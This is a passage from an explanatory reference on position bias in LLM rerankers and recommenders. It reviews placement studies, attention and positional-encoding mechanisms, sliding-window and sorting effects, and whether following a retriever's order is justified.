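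Gemma 4, an open model from Google, consistently favoured earlier items across the ten versions of a test in *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), but the strength of the preference varied at least fivefold, so one model's position bias can be mild or strong depending on the prompt. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models chose about equally often from every place in a list. The exceptions were Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini, two small models that slightly favoured early places.

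The newest of these tests gave models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse, multiple-choice questions about videos. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) reports that a weaker model favoured early options, and that this preference declined down the list. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse, any preference for option A was too small to distinguish from zero, though the paper concludes that position bias has narrowed in such models but not disappeared. The trend was not simple, because mid-ability models from the InternVL3 family avoided option A.

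These results make it less likely that the best current models strongly favour one end of the list, at least when one option is clearly right. Choosing between two near-identical cameras is more like choosing between the two neutral tools, where the order determined most of the choices.

### Why do the studies disagree?

The placement and exposure tests on rerankers differ in several ways at once:

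| Study and items | Model | Extra training for ranking | List length | Source of the ranking | Places that lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues, text passages | RankZephyr, First, ListT5 | Yes | 20 | Written list; label probabilities for First | Late |
| Zheng and colleagues, musical instruments | DeepSeek-R1 | No | 20 | Written list | 10th and 20th (only 1st, 10th and 20th tested) |
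| Du and Liu, résumés | ChatGLM3-6B | No | 15 | Label probabilities | Late, with a slight recovery at the end |
| Du and Liu, résumés | GLM-4-Plus | No | 15 | Written list | Middle |
| Zhang and colleagues, films | Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 25 | Probability of each item's own text | First and last |
| Bito and colleagues, films | Llama-3.2-3B | No | 15, 25 and 50 | Label probabilities | Early |

List length is an unlikely explanation, since Bito and colleagues found the same pattern at all three lengths.

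The last two rows are the closest match, as both studies ranked lists of 25 MovieLens films with the same small Llama model. One difference between them is fine-tuning, which can change how performance varies with position. When Qiao and colleagues trained a reranker on lists in the retriever's order, its performance fell steeply from the first place to the last. Shuffling the training lists made the decline less steep.

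The studies also obtained their rankings differently. Zhang and colleagues scored each film by the probability the model gave its text where it appeared in the prompt, after reading only the candidates before it. Bito and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave the films' labels after reading the whole list. But using label probabilities does not by itself put early items at a disadvantage, because ChatGLM3-6B was also scored that way and favoured the first place.

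The results may also depend on which item a study tracks. In every test in the table that moved the correct answer, the first place was one of the best. The two studies that found a disadvantage in first place tracked an irrelevant item or averaged over all the candidates. The first place might help a good item and hurt a poor one, which would explain some of the disagreement. But those two studies are also the only ones in the table that used Llama-3.2-3B or films, so the model or the data could equally be the cause.

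None of these studies varied the factors one at a time. A useful start would be to run the unmodified Llama-3.2-3B on one set of film lists, get the rankings both ways, and plot separate curves for relevant and irrelevant films. The model is small and open, so the experiment would be cheap.

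## Why does the input order affect the ranking?

Input order affects the ranking partly because a language model processes the candidates as a sequence, so it processes each one with different text in context and at a different distance from the user's request. Fine-tuning on lists that put the best items first can add to the effect. The software around the model can also make the result depend on input order, even when the model has no position bias.

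### Causal attention

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that represent each token as a list of numbers and update these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's list. Most language models use causal attention, in which a token can use information only from itself and the tokens before it. This suits models that learn by predicting the next word, because a model that could look ahead could copy that word instead of predicting it.

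When the model ranks the five cameras from the first part of this reference, it processes A's description with access to only the instructions and the shopper's request. It processes B's description with access to A's as well, and E's with access to all the others. Suppose every camera except A has image stabilisation. The model can take this difference into account while it processes A's description if A comes last, but not if A comes first.

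How much this matters depends on how the software gets the ranking out of the model. Zhang and colleagues scored each item by the probability of its own text, so camera A's score would be final before the model reached camera B. *One Pass, Any Order*, which uses the same kind of score, describes it as

sᵢ = f(H, cᵢ, c₍<ᵢ₎, pᵢ),

where H is what the system knows about the user, cᵢ is the candidate, c₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the candidates listed before it, and pᵢ is its position. A model that writes out its ranking does so after reading the whole list, so it can compare all five cameras at that point, but its representations of the early cameras still contain nothing about the later ones.

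Causal attention gives early and late items different advantages. An early item can influence more of the text that follows, while a late item's representation can include more information about competing items. *ResRank* uses both effects to explain why its reranker lost over 6 points when the BM25 order was reversed. In the normal order, the most relevant passages come early and get more attention. In the reversed order, they come last, and the passages before them cannot use information from them. *ResRank* did not test this explanation separately. Causal attention alone does not determine whether early or late items have the overall advantage, which may be one reason why studies disagree about which positions are at a disadvantage.

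### How influence builds up over many layers

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) proves that causal attention in a simplified transformer favours the start of a text more strongly as layers are added. From the second layer on, a token draws on tokens that have already absorbed information from earlier ones, so the first token influences the last both directly and through the tokens in between.

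The effect appears with just three tokens if each one spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, a third of the last token's information comes from each of the three. In the second layer, the last token again takes a third from each, but by now the first token has supplied half of the second token's information and a third of the last token's. The first token's share of the last token's information is therefore 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 1/3) ≈ 0.61, and it approaches 1 as more layers are added.

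Real models do not collapse onto the first token like this, and Wu and colleagues left the reason as an open problem. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to residual connections, which carry a token's existing numbers forward and add the result of attention to them. This favours recent tokens, because the last token keeps more of its own information. The table shows each token's share of the last token's information in the example, first with attention alone and then with half of every token's information carried over at each layer.

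| Layers | Attention alone: 1st, 2nd, 3rd token | Half carried over: 1st, 2nd, 3rd token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.79, 0.18, 0.04 | 0.45, 0.25, 0.30 |

When half is carried over, the middle token has the least influence after two or three layers, which is a small version of the U-shaped "lost in the middle" pattern.

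In real models, the carried-over share varies by layer. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured it in ten open models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, then used it to predict how strongly each token in a 256-token text influences the model's next word. They compared the predicted and measured influence curves using a distance from 0 (identical) to 1. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the distance averaged 0.09 with the measured shares, 0.62 with attention alone, and 0.60 with the share fixed at one half. With a fixed half, the first token still dominates in a model with dozens of layers. The measured curves and the predictions based on measured shares were often U-shaped.

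The U shape may be present before a model has learned anything. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives it from the architecture alone and describes it as inevitable in deep models with causal attention. In the small model Qwen2-0.5B, the shape persisted through the first 100 steps of training, and the middle became weaker relative to the end. That is a tiny part of a training run, so longer or different training might still flatten the curve.

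All this theory concerns how much a token influences the next word, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to task performance for future work. In recommenders, an item's position in the candidate list also differs from its position in the prompt. *One Pass, Any Order* and Zhang and colleagues put an instruction and up to 20 items from the user's history before the 25 candidates, so the first candidate is not far from the middle of the prompt. A U-shaped curve over such a prompt would favour the end of the candidate list over its beginning, which would fit Bito and colleagues' finding that an unmodified Llama-3.2-3B gave early films less exposure. In passage reranking, usually only a short instruction and a query come before the list, so the first passage is close to the start of the prompt, where the theory predicts an advantage. This difference could explain part of the disagreement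 between the studies, but that is a conjecture. Shortening the user's history and checking whether the favoured positions move would be a simple test.

### Rotary position encoding

Models also need each token's position, and most current ones get it from rotary position encoding (RoPE). For each token, the model computes two lists of numbers, called a query and a key. How much attention one token gives another depends on how well its query matches the other's key. RoPE splits both lists into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The match between two arrows depends on the angle between them, so it also depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

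Moving a camera to a different place in the list changes its distance from the shopper's request, and RoPE makes the model's calculation depend on that distance. *One Pass, Any Order* calls this offset drift and identifies two sources of position bias: offset drift and attention between candidates.

Papers on reranking often say that RoPE makes attention fade with distance. Qiao and colleagues, for example, give this as a reason why rerankers neglect late passages. The claim holds if the query and key vectors start out pointing the same way, because rotation then turns them apart. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) argue that this is a special case. If the vectors start out pointing in different directions, rotation can bring them closer together, so attention can also grow with distance. Barbero and colleagues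 proved that for random queries and keys the average match is the same at every distance, and that for any query and any chosen distance there is a key that gets the most attention at that distance.

The effect of moving a product also depends on how fast the arrows rotate. The fastest turn by 1 radian (57 degrees) per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. In a list of 25 products with 40 tokens each, moving a product from first place to last shifts it by 960 tokens. This turns the slowest arrows by about 0.1 radian (5.5 degrees), which would reduce a perfect match between two arrows by less than half a percent. Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, relies mostly on slow arrows. It uses the fast ones in a few places to pick out particular positions, such as the token just before the current one.

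Wu and colleagues found that RoPE makes attention fade with distance, but the fading was weak even under their assumption that the model uses only RoPE's slowest rotations. In their analysis, the growing influence of early tokens over many layers counteracts this fading. RoPE therefore lets a model treat the same item differently depending on its position, but it gives no firm reason to expect later items to rank lower.

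### Extra attention to the first token

Language models give a great deal of attention to the first token of a text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt for Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of the attention went to that token. Qiao and colleagues list this phenomenon among the causes of position bias in rerankers, citing earlier work on it. The link is weaker than it looks, because the first token is usually a marker for the start of the text and isn't part of any product's text.

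*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains why models direct attention that a part of the model does not need to the first token. Every later token can attend to it, and it remains stable because no earlier tokens exist for attention to change it with.

Barbero and colleagues examined one such part of Gemma 7B, which becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it attends to the opening marker, whose numbers are so small that almost nothing changes. The researchers also found that changing a single word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", had effects that spread much further through the model when they removed the opening marker. The extra attention seems to work mainly as an off switch that keeps tokens from blending into one another, so it may not help the camera at the top of the list.

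### Does the architecture cause the bias in rerankers?

Theories about attention become more convincing if changing the attention changes the rankings. Zhang and colleagues compared rerankers with different designs on lists of 25 films, moving one irrelevant film through all the positions as described in the previous part:

| Reranker | What a candidate's representation can draw on | Gap between best and worst position (ranks) | Tau between shuffled runs |
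|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | The user's history and earlier candidates | 3.09 | 0.85 |
| T5 encoder | The whole prompt | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Order-invariant version of Llama-3.2-3B | The user's history only | 0.06 | 0.99 |

T5 is an older Google model whose encoder reads in both directions, so its representation of each candidate can include information from all the others. Its smaller gap is consistent with the idea that causal attention causes much of the bias. But the T5 reranker also differed in its base model, loss function, scoring method and training length (2,000 steps instead of 500). Any of these could have contributed, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that reading in both directions reduced the gap. Input order still had some effect on the T5 model, which also receives information about each token's position.

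The third row is better evidence because the order-invariant reranker used the same base model, training data, loss function and scoring method as the one in the first row. It differed only in that it blocks attention between candidates and numbers each candidate's tokens as if that candidate came directly after the user's history. With both changes, the gap almost vanished.

Zhang and colleagues also made each change alone and repeated their test of how often a reordering can lift an irrelevant film into the top five. The rate was 12% for the ordinary reranker, 7% with attention between candidates blocked, 9% with shared position numbers and 0% with both changes. So either mechanism can produce some position bias on its own. With only 300 films in the test, the difference between 7% and 9% is too small to show which mechanism matters more.

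*One Pass, Any Order* ran a similar experiment and concluded that attention between candidates is the main cause. Tau between shuffled runs was 0.89 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.92 with attention between candidates blocked, and 0.54 with shared position numbers. Combining the two changes gave 0.99. The 0.54 is hard to interpret because that variant also ranked films badly. Its nDCG@5 was 0.25, compared with 0.77 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.16 for the model without fine-tuning, so training may have failed. Sharing position numbers reduced ranking quality much less in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

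Telling the model to ignore the order made little difference. Zhang and colleagues tried five wordings of this instruction on Llama-3.2-3B, and the gap stayed between 2.93 and 3.20 ranks. This also suggests that the bias comes from the calculation rather than a misunderstanding of the task. But their reranker scores films by the probability of their text and was trained with one fixed instruction, so a chat assistant might respond more to such a request.

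### Training lists with the best items on top

Rerankers for text passages often learn from lists that a retriever has put in order. Qiao and colleagues examined a widely used training set in which GPT-4 had ranked the passages for 5,000 web queries from the MS MARCO collection. Passages near the top of the input were much more likely to be near the top of GPT-4's ranking. A model that trains on such lists can learn position as a shortcut, lowering its error by favouring early passages whatever they contain.

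As the previous part described, shuffling the training lists weakened a reranker's bias but did not remove it. Skewed training lists can therefore strengthen the bias, but they are not its only source.

Position bias can also arise when the training lists contain no shortcut based on position. Zhang and colleagues placed the films that each user later chose at random positions in the training lists, so position carried no information about which film was right, but their reranker was still biased. Showing the model reordered versions of the lists hardly helped, which makes sense if there was no shortcut to remove. The share of irrelevant films that a reordering could lift into the top five fell from 12% to 11.7%. DeepSeek-R1 and the unmodified Llama-3.2-3B also showed position bias, though neither had extra training for ranking. They may have learned a similar shortcut from ordinary text,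 since web pages often list the best products first, but the tests on these models did not cover this.

Wu and colleagues separated the two causes in very small networks. Each network read eight labelled items, then a ninth item, and had to give the label of the matching item among the eight. In one experiment, the match was placed at random during training. The networks still favoured early positions, and more layers strengthened this preference. In another, the match was always first or last during training. Networks with RoPE then did best when the match was at either end and worst when it was in the middle. A network with causal attention but no position encoding learned to favour only the first position.

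The U shape did not appear when the training data had no position bias or had other kinds of position bias. Architecture and data seem to work together in these networks. Causal attention creates a preference for the start, and position encoding lets the network learn a preference for other places if that preference helps on the training data. The networks had only a few layers and used no real text, so the results show that these causes can produce position bias, but not how much each contributes in a large reranker.

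### Weak descriptions and close decisions

A small position effect can change the ranking of nearly equal items. Suppose the favoured place in a list adds 0.3 to a camera's score. If two cameras deserve scores of 2.0 and 1.9, whichever is in that place will rank higher. If they deserve 2.0 and 1.0, the better camera will rank higher in either order. Frohmann and colleagues cite research on models that judge two answers side by side, which found that how much order affects the verdict depends on how much the answers differ in quality.

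Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-RankFusion*, also treat position as an amount added to the score. They asked seven models which of two web passages was more relevant, testing every pair among 100 passages per query in both orders. Averaged over all pairs, Llama-3-70B favoured the passage shown second by 3.14 in log-odds. If position adds to the score, the passage shown first would win only when the model preferred its content by more than 23 to 1. For GPT-4, the corresponding figure was 1.2 to 1. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows how much the added amount can vary.

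By the same reasoning, order should matter more when a model has little information about the items, because many scores will then be close together. Zhang and colleagues' results partly fit this. Position mattered least for films, whose entries include structured details such as genre, and more for fashion and books, where the Amazon data is sparser.

This correlation is imperfect, and it comes from three datasets that differ in many other ways. The fashion reranker received only five past purchases per user, compared with 20 for books, and its average nDCG@10 was lower (0.45 against 0.62), yet order mattered less for fashion than for books. A direct test would remove details from the descriptions of the same films and measure whether the gap grows.

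### Windows that move up the list

Many rerankers cannot reliably order 100 candidates in one call, so the software gives them shorter lists and combines the results. The usual method for passages, described for example in *ReasonRank* (2025), is a sliding window of 20 candidates that starts at the bottom of the list and moves up 10 places at a time. Czinczoll, Liu and Betello applied this kind of window to Amazon product searches in *Iterative Reranking as a Compute-Scaling Method for LLM-based Rankers*.

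With 100 candidates, the model first ranks those at positions 81 to 100. The top ten move to positions 81 to 90 and the other ten to positions 91 to 100. The next window covers positions 71 to 90, so it contains those top ten and ten new candidates. The ninth and last window covers positions 1 to 20.

A very good camera that the retriever put at position 95 must finish in the top half of all nine windows to reach the final top ten. If it misses once, it is left out of every later window. It also enters each later window in the back half, because the winners of one window come after the new candidates in the next. Even if it ranks first in one window, it is only 11th in the input to the next. An equally good camera at position 15 has to get through only two windows.

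If, for illustration, such a camera has a 5% chance of wrongly ending up in the bottom half of any window, and these chances are independent, the camera at position 95 has a 0.95⁹, or 63%, chance of reaching the top ten. The camera at position 15 has a 0.95², or 90%, chance.

| Starting position | Windows to get through | Chance of reaching the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1 | 95% |
| 11–20 | 2 | 90% |
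| 41–50 | 5 | 77% |
| 81–100 | 9 | 63% |

The model in this example has no position bias within a window. If it did worse with late items, the difference between the two cameras would grow. With a 10% risk in the back half of a window and 5% in the front half, the camera at position 95 would reach the top ten 39% of the time, while the camera at position 15 would reach it 86% of the time. If the model favoured late items, the difference would shrink.

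Assuming independence is pessimistic, because a model that ranks a camera highly in one window will probably do so in the next, and the competition near the bottom of the list is usually weak. In practice, the sliding window brings up many good items. Clavié, Shandilya and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Deal With It*, using Gemini 3 Flash on ten collections of search queries. Reranking only BM25's top 20 gave an average nDCG@10 of 53.8 out of 100, and sliding a window over all 100 candidates gave 57.9. But these averages don't show how often the procedure drops a good item that started near the bottom of the list.

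A second pass that starts from the first pass's ranking gives dropped items another chance, but extra passes do not reliably improve product rankings. Czinczoll and colleagues ran five passes on 1,000 Amazon searches, most of them chosen to be difficult. RankZephyr's nDCG@5 rose from 76.0 to 76.7, but Qwen3-8B's fell from 82.1 to 79.9 and Gemma3-4B's from 76.6 to 73.8.

### Groups with a fixed number of winners

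Sliding windows are slow because the calls must run one after another. Some newer methods split the candidates into groups, rank the groups at the same time and send a fixed number of items from each to a final round. These methods can eliminate items that the retriever ranked highly.

Suppose the software splits a list of 100 cameras into five consecutive groups of 20, and the best four from each group advance to a final round. If the retriever is good, the ten best cameras may all be in the first group. The software then drops six of them but keeps four weaker cameras from positions 81 to 100. This happens even if the model ranks every group perfectly. Clavié and colleagues point out that consecutive groups cut more good items as the retriever gets better.

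In a test with Gemini 3 Flash, grouping consecutive candidates gave an average nDCG@10 of 54.9, while assigning candidates one at a time to each group in turn gave 57.6. BlitzRank, which groups consecutive candidates by default, has an extra step that checks whether any eliminated passages belong in the top ten. It needed this step for 59% of queries.

Splitting a list also changes which items a model reads together. Frohmann and colleagues found that a candidate's score depends on the other candidates in the same prompt, even when the order stays fixed. When they shuffled pools of 100 passages and cut them into windows of 20, each passage got both a new position and new neighbours. Some of the instability they measured in these pools therefore comes from the change in neighbours.

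### Items the model leaves out

When a model leaves candidates out of its written ranking, the software usually appends them in input order, a fallback that goes back to RankGPT. If the model reads the five cameras as A, B, C, D, E and answers only "D > B", the software completes the ranking as D, B, A, C, E. If the input order is E, D, C, B, A and the model gives the same answer, the final ranking is D, B, E, C, A. Three of the ten pairs have swapped, so tau between the two rankings is 0.4.

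Among the items the model omits, the rule favours those that came earliest in the input. If the model ranks only six candidates in a sliding window of 20, the software fills places 7 to 10 with the first four omitted items, which move up to the next window. The other ten drop out. Items carried over from the previous window start in the back half of the current one, so they are among the last to benefit.

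Qiao and colleagues warn that this fallback can make position bias worse because it preserves the retriever's order. The effect is small for a model that nearly always completes its lists, but it can dominate the result for one that omits as many items as Qwen3-32B did in the test by Laftchiev and colleagues.

### Sorting with inconsistent comparisons

Pairwise rerankers that use a sorting algorithm to save calls can depend on the input order in another way. Sorting algorithms rely on consistent answers, meaning that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X must be better than Z.

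Language models' comparisons of passages are not always consistent with one another. Zeng and colleagues counted a pair as a tie if the model gave conflicting answers when the two passages were swapped. Depending on the model, between 2.6% and 6% of groups of three passages were inconsistent. In the most common case, X tied with Y and Y tied with Z, but Z beat X. Full circles, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, were rare.

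Bubble sort is a simple algorithm that compares neighbours and swaps them if the lower one is better. In this case, its result depends on the starting order, even though every comparison gives the same answer each time. If the list starts as X, Y, Z, it compares Y with Z and then X with Y, finds two ties, and stops with X on top. If the list starts as Z, Y, X, it again finds two ties, and Z stays on top. In both cases, it never compares X with Z.

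A long list contains many such obstacles. To get from place 100 to the top, an item has to beat the items above it one after another, and a single tie is enough to stop its climb in that round. Heapsort, another algorithm, arranges the items in a tree in which no item is more than six steps from the top when there are 100. Zeng and colleagues ran both algorithms on the BM25 order and on its reverse and measured nDCG@10, here out of 100:

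| Model | Bubble sort, BM25 order | Bubble sort, reversed | Heapsort, BM25 order | Heapsort, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.4 | 65.0 | 73.8 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.4 | 41.5 | 68.5 | 65.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 65.1 | 39.9 | 69.1 | 66.0 |

Reversing the list lowered Mixtral-8x7B's score by 25 points with bubble sort but only 3 with heapsort, using the same model and passages. The study tested only this one reversal, so a different starting order might lower heapsort's score more. It appeared in April 2026 but used models from 2024 and earlier, and newer models may give contradictory answers less often. Even so, a builder who finds that a ranking changes with the input order should check the sorting and window code before concluding that the model is the cause.

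## Is it a mistake to follow the retrieval order?

Following the retrieval order is reasonable when a good retriever has sorted the list by relevance, because an item's rank is then evidence of its quality. It is a mistake when the order reflects something else, and the usual prompts don't specify which case applies. Tests on text passages suggest that a reranker gains little from the order if it judges the items well.

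### Rank as evidence

Suppose a shop's records show that the best camera for a query is first in the candidate list 40% of the time and tenth 2% of the time. Before anyone reads a description, the first camera is 20 times as likely as the tenth to be the best. The model then reads both descriptions, and the text favours the tenth camera by 5 to 1. Bayes' rule combines the two pieces of evidence by multiplying the odds:

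(0.40 / 0.02) × (1 / 5) = 4.

The first camera is still four times as likely as the tenth to be the best. If one of the two is the best, an assistant that recommends the tenth based on the text alone will be wrong four times out of five.

Some researchers defend order-sensitive rerankers because retrievers already sort roughly by relevance. *ResRank* argues that the problem is "naturally mitigated in practice" for this reason, and Gruber advises builders to keep the retriever's order. People seem to reason similarly. In an experiment described in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, searchers mostly clicked the top result even when expert judges considered the second one more relevant. The searchers may have done this because they trusted the search engine.

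Rank is most useful when the retriever has information that the reranker lacks. Gruber tested long German documents of about 8,400 tokens but gave the rerankers only the first 1,024. An embedding model's ranking scored an nDCG@10 of 0.550, and all 31 rerankers lowered that score. Perplexity Decider v1.2 lowered it less when it read the 20 documents together in the retriever's order (to 0.524) than when it judged them one by one (to 0.465). The order presumably carried information about the text the reranker wasn't given. A shop's retriever may likewise have purchase data showing that customers like a camera with a dull description.

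The calculation above treats rank and text as separate evidence, but they often aren't. If BM25 ranked the tenth camera low because its description shares few words with the query, a model that reads the description already has that information. Counting it again through the rank overstates the case for the first camera.

### What is the order worth to a reranker?

The shuffle test by Qiao and colleagues gives a first estimate. Three rerankers lost little in that test. Contriever, the embedding retriever that supplied the passages, averaged an nDCG@10 of 43.1 out of 100 on the ten BEIR collections.

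| Reranker | Retriever's order | Random order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51.6 | 49.8 | 1.8 |
| RankZephyr | 51.1 | 49.8 | 1.3 |
| DebiasFirst, trained to treat all positions alike | 52.4 | 52.0 | 0.4 |
| Variant trained without reordered lists | 50.2 | 40.3 | 9.9 |

First and RankZephyr improved on the retriever by at least 8 points and kept most of that gain when the passages were shuffled. DebiasFirst scored higher with a random order than the other two did with the retriever's order. It hardly used the order and did not seem to require it to rank well, so the passages' text must have contained most of the useful information in the order.

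The 1.8 points that First lost are therefore a poor measure of how useful the retrieval order is. A model that sensibly uses rank as evidence loses points when the order becomes random, but so does a model that handles late passages poorly, because shuffling moves more of the good passages there. The table doesn't show how much each contributed to the loss. DebiasFirst's result suggests that much of it came from poor handling of late passages, although DebiasFirst's training may also have made it better at ranking passages in general.

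The last row shows the danger of relying too much on the order. In the usual order, this variant scored only 1.4 points below First, so a builder who tested it that way might have seen little wrong with it. In random order, it scored below the retriever itself. Older systems could be nearly as fragile. *ListT5* (2024) reports that RankGPT with GPT-3.5 lost 8.8 points when its input was shuffled.

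Comparing the same model with and without the order is a cleaner way to measure the order's value. Gruber did this with Perplexity Decider v1.3 on 35 test sets. The model scored 0.538 when it was given the whole list in the retriever's order, 0.532 when it rated each passage alone, and 0.520 when it was given the list shuffled. Seeing the retriever's order added at most 0.006, while a random order lowered the score by 0.012 compared with no order. For the previous version, v1.2, rating each passage alone was slightly better (0.540 against 0.534).

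That version scored 0.657 in the SciFact shuffle test, below BM25's 0.679. It scored 0.800 when it judged the passages one by one, so it could tell good passages from bad ones without the order, but it relied on the order when it had to compare up to 100 at once.

### When the order means something else

The argument from evidence depends on how the list was sorted. If ten cameras are listed in random order, each has a 10% chance of being the best, and the same 5-to-1 evidence from the text makes the tenth camera five times as likely as the first to be the best. The prompt could be identical whether the cameras were ranked by relevance or shuffled.

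The simplest example is a random order. If sellers pay for the top places, the order mainly reflects their advertising budgets. If a shop lists its newest products first, the order reflects their age. Popularity is harder to dismiss, since good products do tend to sell, but some of a bestseller's sales may come from having been listed first. Qiao and colleagues mention news feeds sorted by recency and searches that merge results from several sources without a common score. Gruber also warns about such merged lists. A shopping agent creates one when it collects products from five shops and lists them shop by shop.

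A model could make better use of the order if the prompt stated where the order came from. The widely used RankLLM prompt, which Lv and colleagues reproduce, doesn't state this, and neither do the recommendation prompts in the first part of this reference. The model can at best guess from the items, for instance if the first few fit the query and the last few clearly don't.

Giving the model the retriever's scores does not reliably solve the problem. Seetharaman, Dhole and Bansal (2025), in *InsertRank*, tried this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on two collections of difficult searches:

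| Input | BRIGHT (reasoning) | R2MED (medicine) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 order, no scores | 0.334 | 0.480 |
| BM25 order, with scores | 0.345 | 0.484 |
| Random order, no scores | 0.285 | 0.488 |
| Random order, with scores | 0.322 | 0.445 |

On BRIGHT, adding BM25 scores to the shuffled list recovered three-quarters of the ranking quality lost to shuffling. On R2MED, shuffling did not reduce ranking quality, and adding the scores made the ranking worse. BM25's own ranking did better on R2MED (0.377) than on BRIGHT (0.265). Results from different collections are only roughly comparable, but the model seems to have relied more on the retrieval order where that order was less reliable. To use BM25 scores well, the model would also need information about how often BM25 ranks documents correctly for that kind of query.

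Trust in the retriever also can't explain every preference that rerankers show. If rerankers favoured items because rank is evidence of relevance, the first item would get the largest advantage and later items progressively less. But Zhang and colleagues tested a film reranker that favoured positions slightly below the top, and Bito and colleagues found that the unmodified Llama-3.2-3B gave early films less exposure than later ones.

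*Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) compares three rerankers that use a language model's attention to score passages. They usually did best with the retriever's original order. But on SciDocs, a set of scientific papers, the retriever's own ranking scored 22.5, higher than any of the three rerankers, and all three did better when they received that ranking in reverse. If they had been using rank as evidence, reversing such a good list should have hurt them. *Glance* (2026) found a weaker hint of the same pattern on 100 SciFact queries. BM25's order gave the lowest score of the five orders tested (0.678, against 0.693 for the best), though the difference is small enough to be chance.

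### Why a low final rank does not prove bias

Late-listed items usually finish low in a live system, but this would happen even without position bias. If the shop from the first example had a perfect reranker that ignored the order, the camera listed first would still come out on top 40% of the time and the camera listed tenth 2% of the time, because that is how often each is the best. Position and relevance are confounded, meaning they vary together, so we can't tell from the final ranks alone which is responsible.

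Agreement between the retriever's ranking and the model's is equally inconclusive. Arat and Sefer (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools*, had three models rank 345 sets of eight news articles by relevance to the first sentence of an editor's summary. The articles were shuffled, and the models were not given BM25's ranking. Tau between the models' rankings and BM25's was still 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.33 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.41 for GPT-5-mini. A tau of 0.41 means that about 70% of the pairs were in the same order. Both rankings were based on much the same text. In a live system, where the model receives the articles in BM25's order, an auditor could easily mistake that agreement for position bias.

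Ties can also make a model appear to follow the retriever. GPT-6 Luna rounds its probabilities, and Gruber found that it gave the 100 candidates for a SciFact query only four or five different scores. The software left tied passages in BM25's order, and for 32% of the queries the final top ten was the same as BM25's. Keeping BM25's order for ties is arguably sensible, since it affects only passages the model scored equally. On a set of biology questions, breaking the ties at random lowered the average score from 0.315 to 0.293.

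Only a test that changes the order independently of the items' quality, such as a shuffle or placement test, can separate the effect of position from that of relevance. The same is true of research on human clicks. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2022) could measure how a hotel's position affected Expedia's customers because the company had ranked hotels at random in about 30% of search sessions. More data from a fixed ranking does not help. According to *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025), a common type of click model can recover the effect of position only if some documents change places or different documents share features. One of the product-search studies in the next part of this reference is open to the objection that it did not separate position from relevance.

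### Do the test labels favour highly retrieved items?

Relevance judgments depend to a large extent on what search systems rank highly, because nobody can read a whole collection for every query. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021) describes the usual solution, called pooling, in which judges grade the top results of many search systems. Most quality measures then treat every ungraded document as irrelevant.

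MS MARCO, the source of training lists for many passage rerankers, used a much narrower pool. Each annotator saw ten passages from the top documents of one search engine, Bing, and marked a passage that contained an answer (Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues, 2021, *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*). In the development set, 94% of queries have only one passage marked relevant. Arabzadeh and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare the marked passages with a neural ranker's first choice. For the 5,112 queries where the two differed, the workers preferred the ranker's choice 59% of the time, although the official score counts it as a mistake.

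The queries were also selected. *On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO* (2022) reports that annotators found no answer for 38 to 45% of the original queries, which the ranking tasks then left out. Pooling results from several systems turned up answers to most of the omitted queries. The ranking tasks kept the queries that Bing's top results could answer, so trusting a retriever looks wiser on them than it would on the full set.

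The effect on rerankers may still be modest. *BEIR* (2021) reports that grading 980 previously ungraded query-document pairs for TREC-COVID, a set of searches about the pandemic, raised the score of ANCE, an embedding retriever, from 0.654 to 0.735. BM25's score rose only from 0.656 to 0.668, and a reranker working on BM25's top 100 gained just 0.003, because judges had already graded nearly everything in the reranker's top ten. The problem also varies between collections. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) simulated incomplete pools and found that a system could lose up to 0.055 in nDCG@10 on TREC-COVID but no more than 0.008 on NQ, a set of questions people typed into Google.

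Whatever its size, this bias probably makes the retrieval order look more valuable than it is. A reranker loses points when it moves a good but ungraded passage up from the end of the list. Recommendation data have a similar flaw, because people can rate or buy only the items they have come across, and an earlier ranking often determined which items those were. For short lists of products, a cheap remedy is to have people grade all 25 candidates in random order, without showing them the retriever's ranking.

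## Do AI shopping tools favour the products listed first?

AI shopping tools often favour products listed first, but the first position is not always the best. In randomised tests on a mock shop page, three models from 2025 bought products more often when they appeared in the top row than when the same products appeared in the bottom row. The favoured positions within the row differed by model. The stronger claim that the last search result has almost no chance of being recommended comes from an experiment that did not shuffle the products, so the result may reflect the products themselves rather than their positions.

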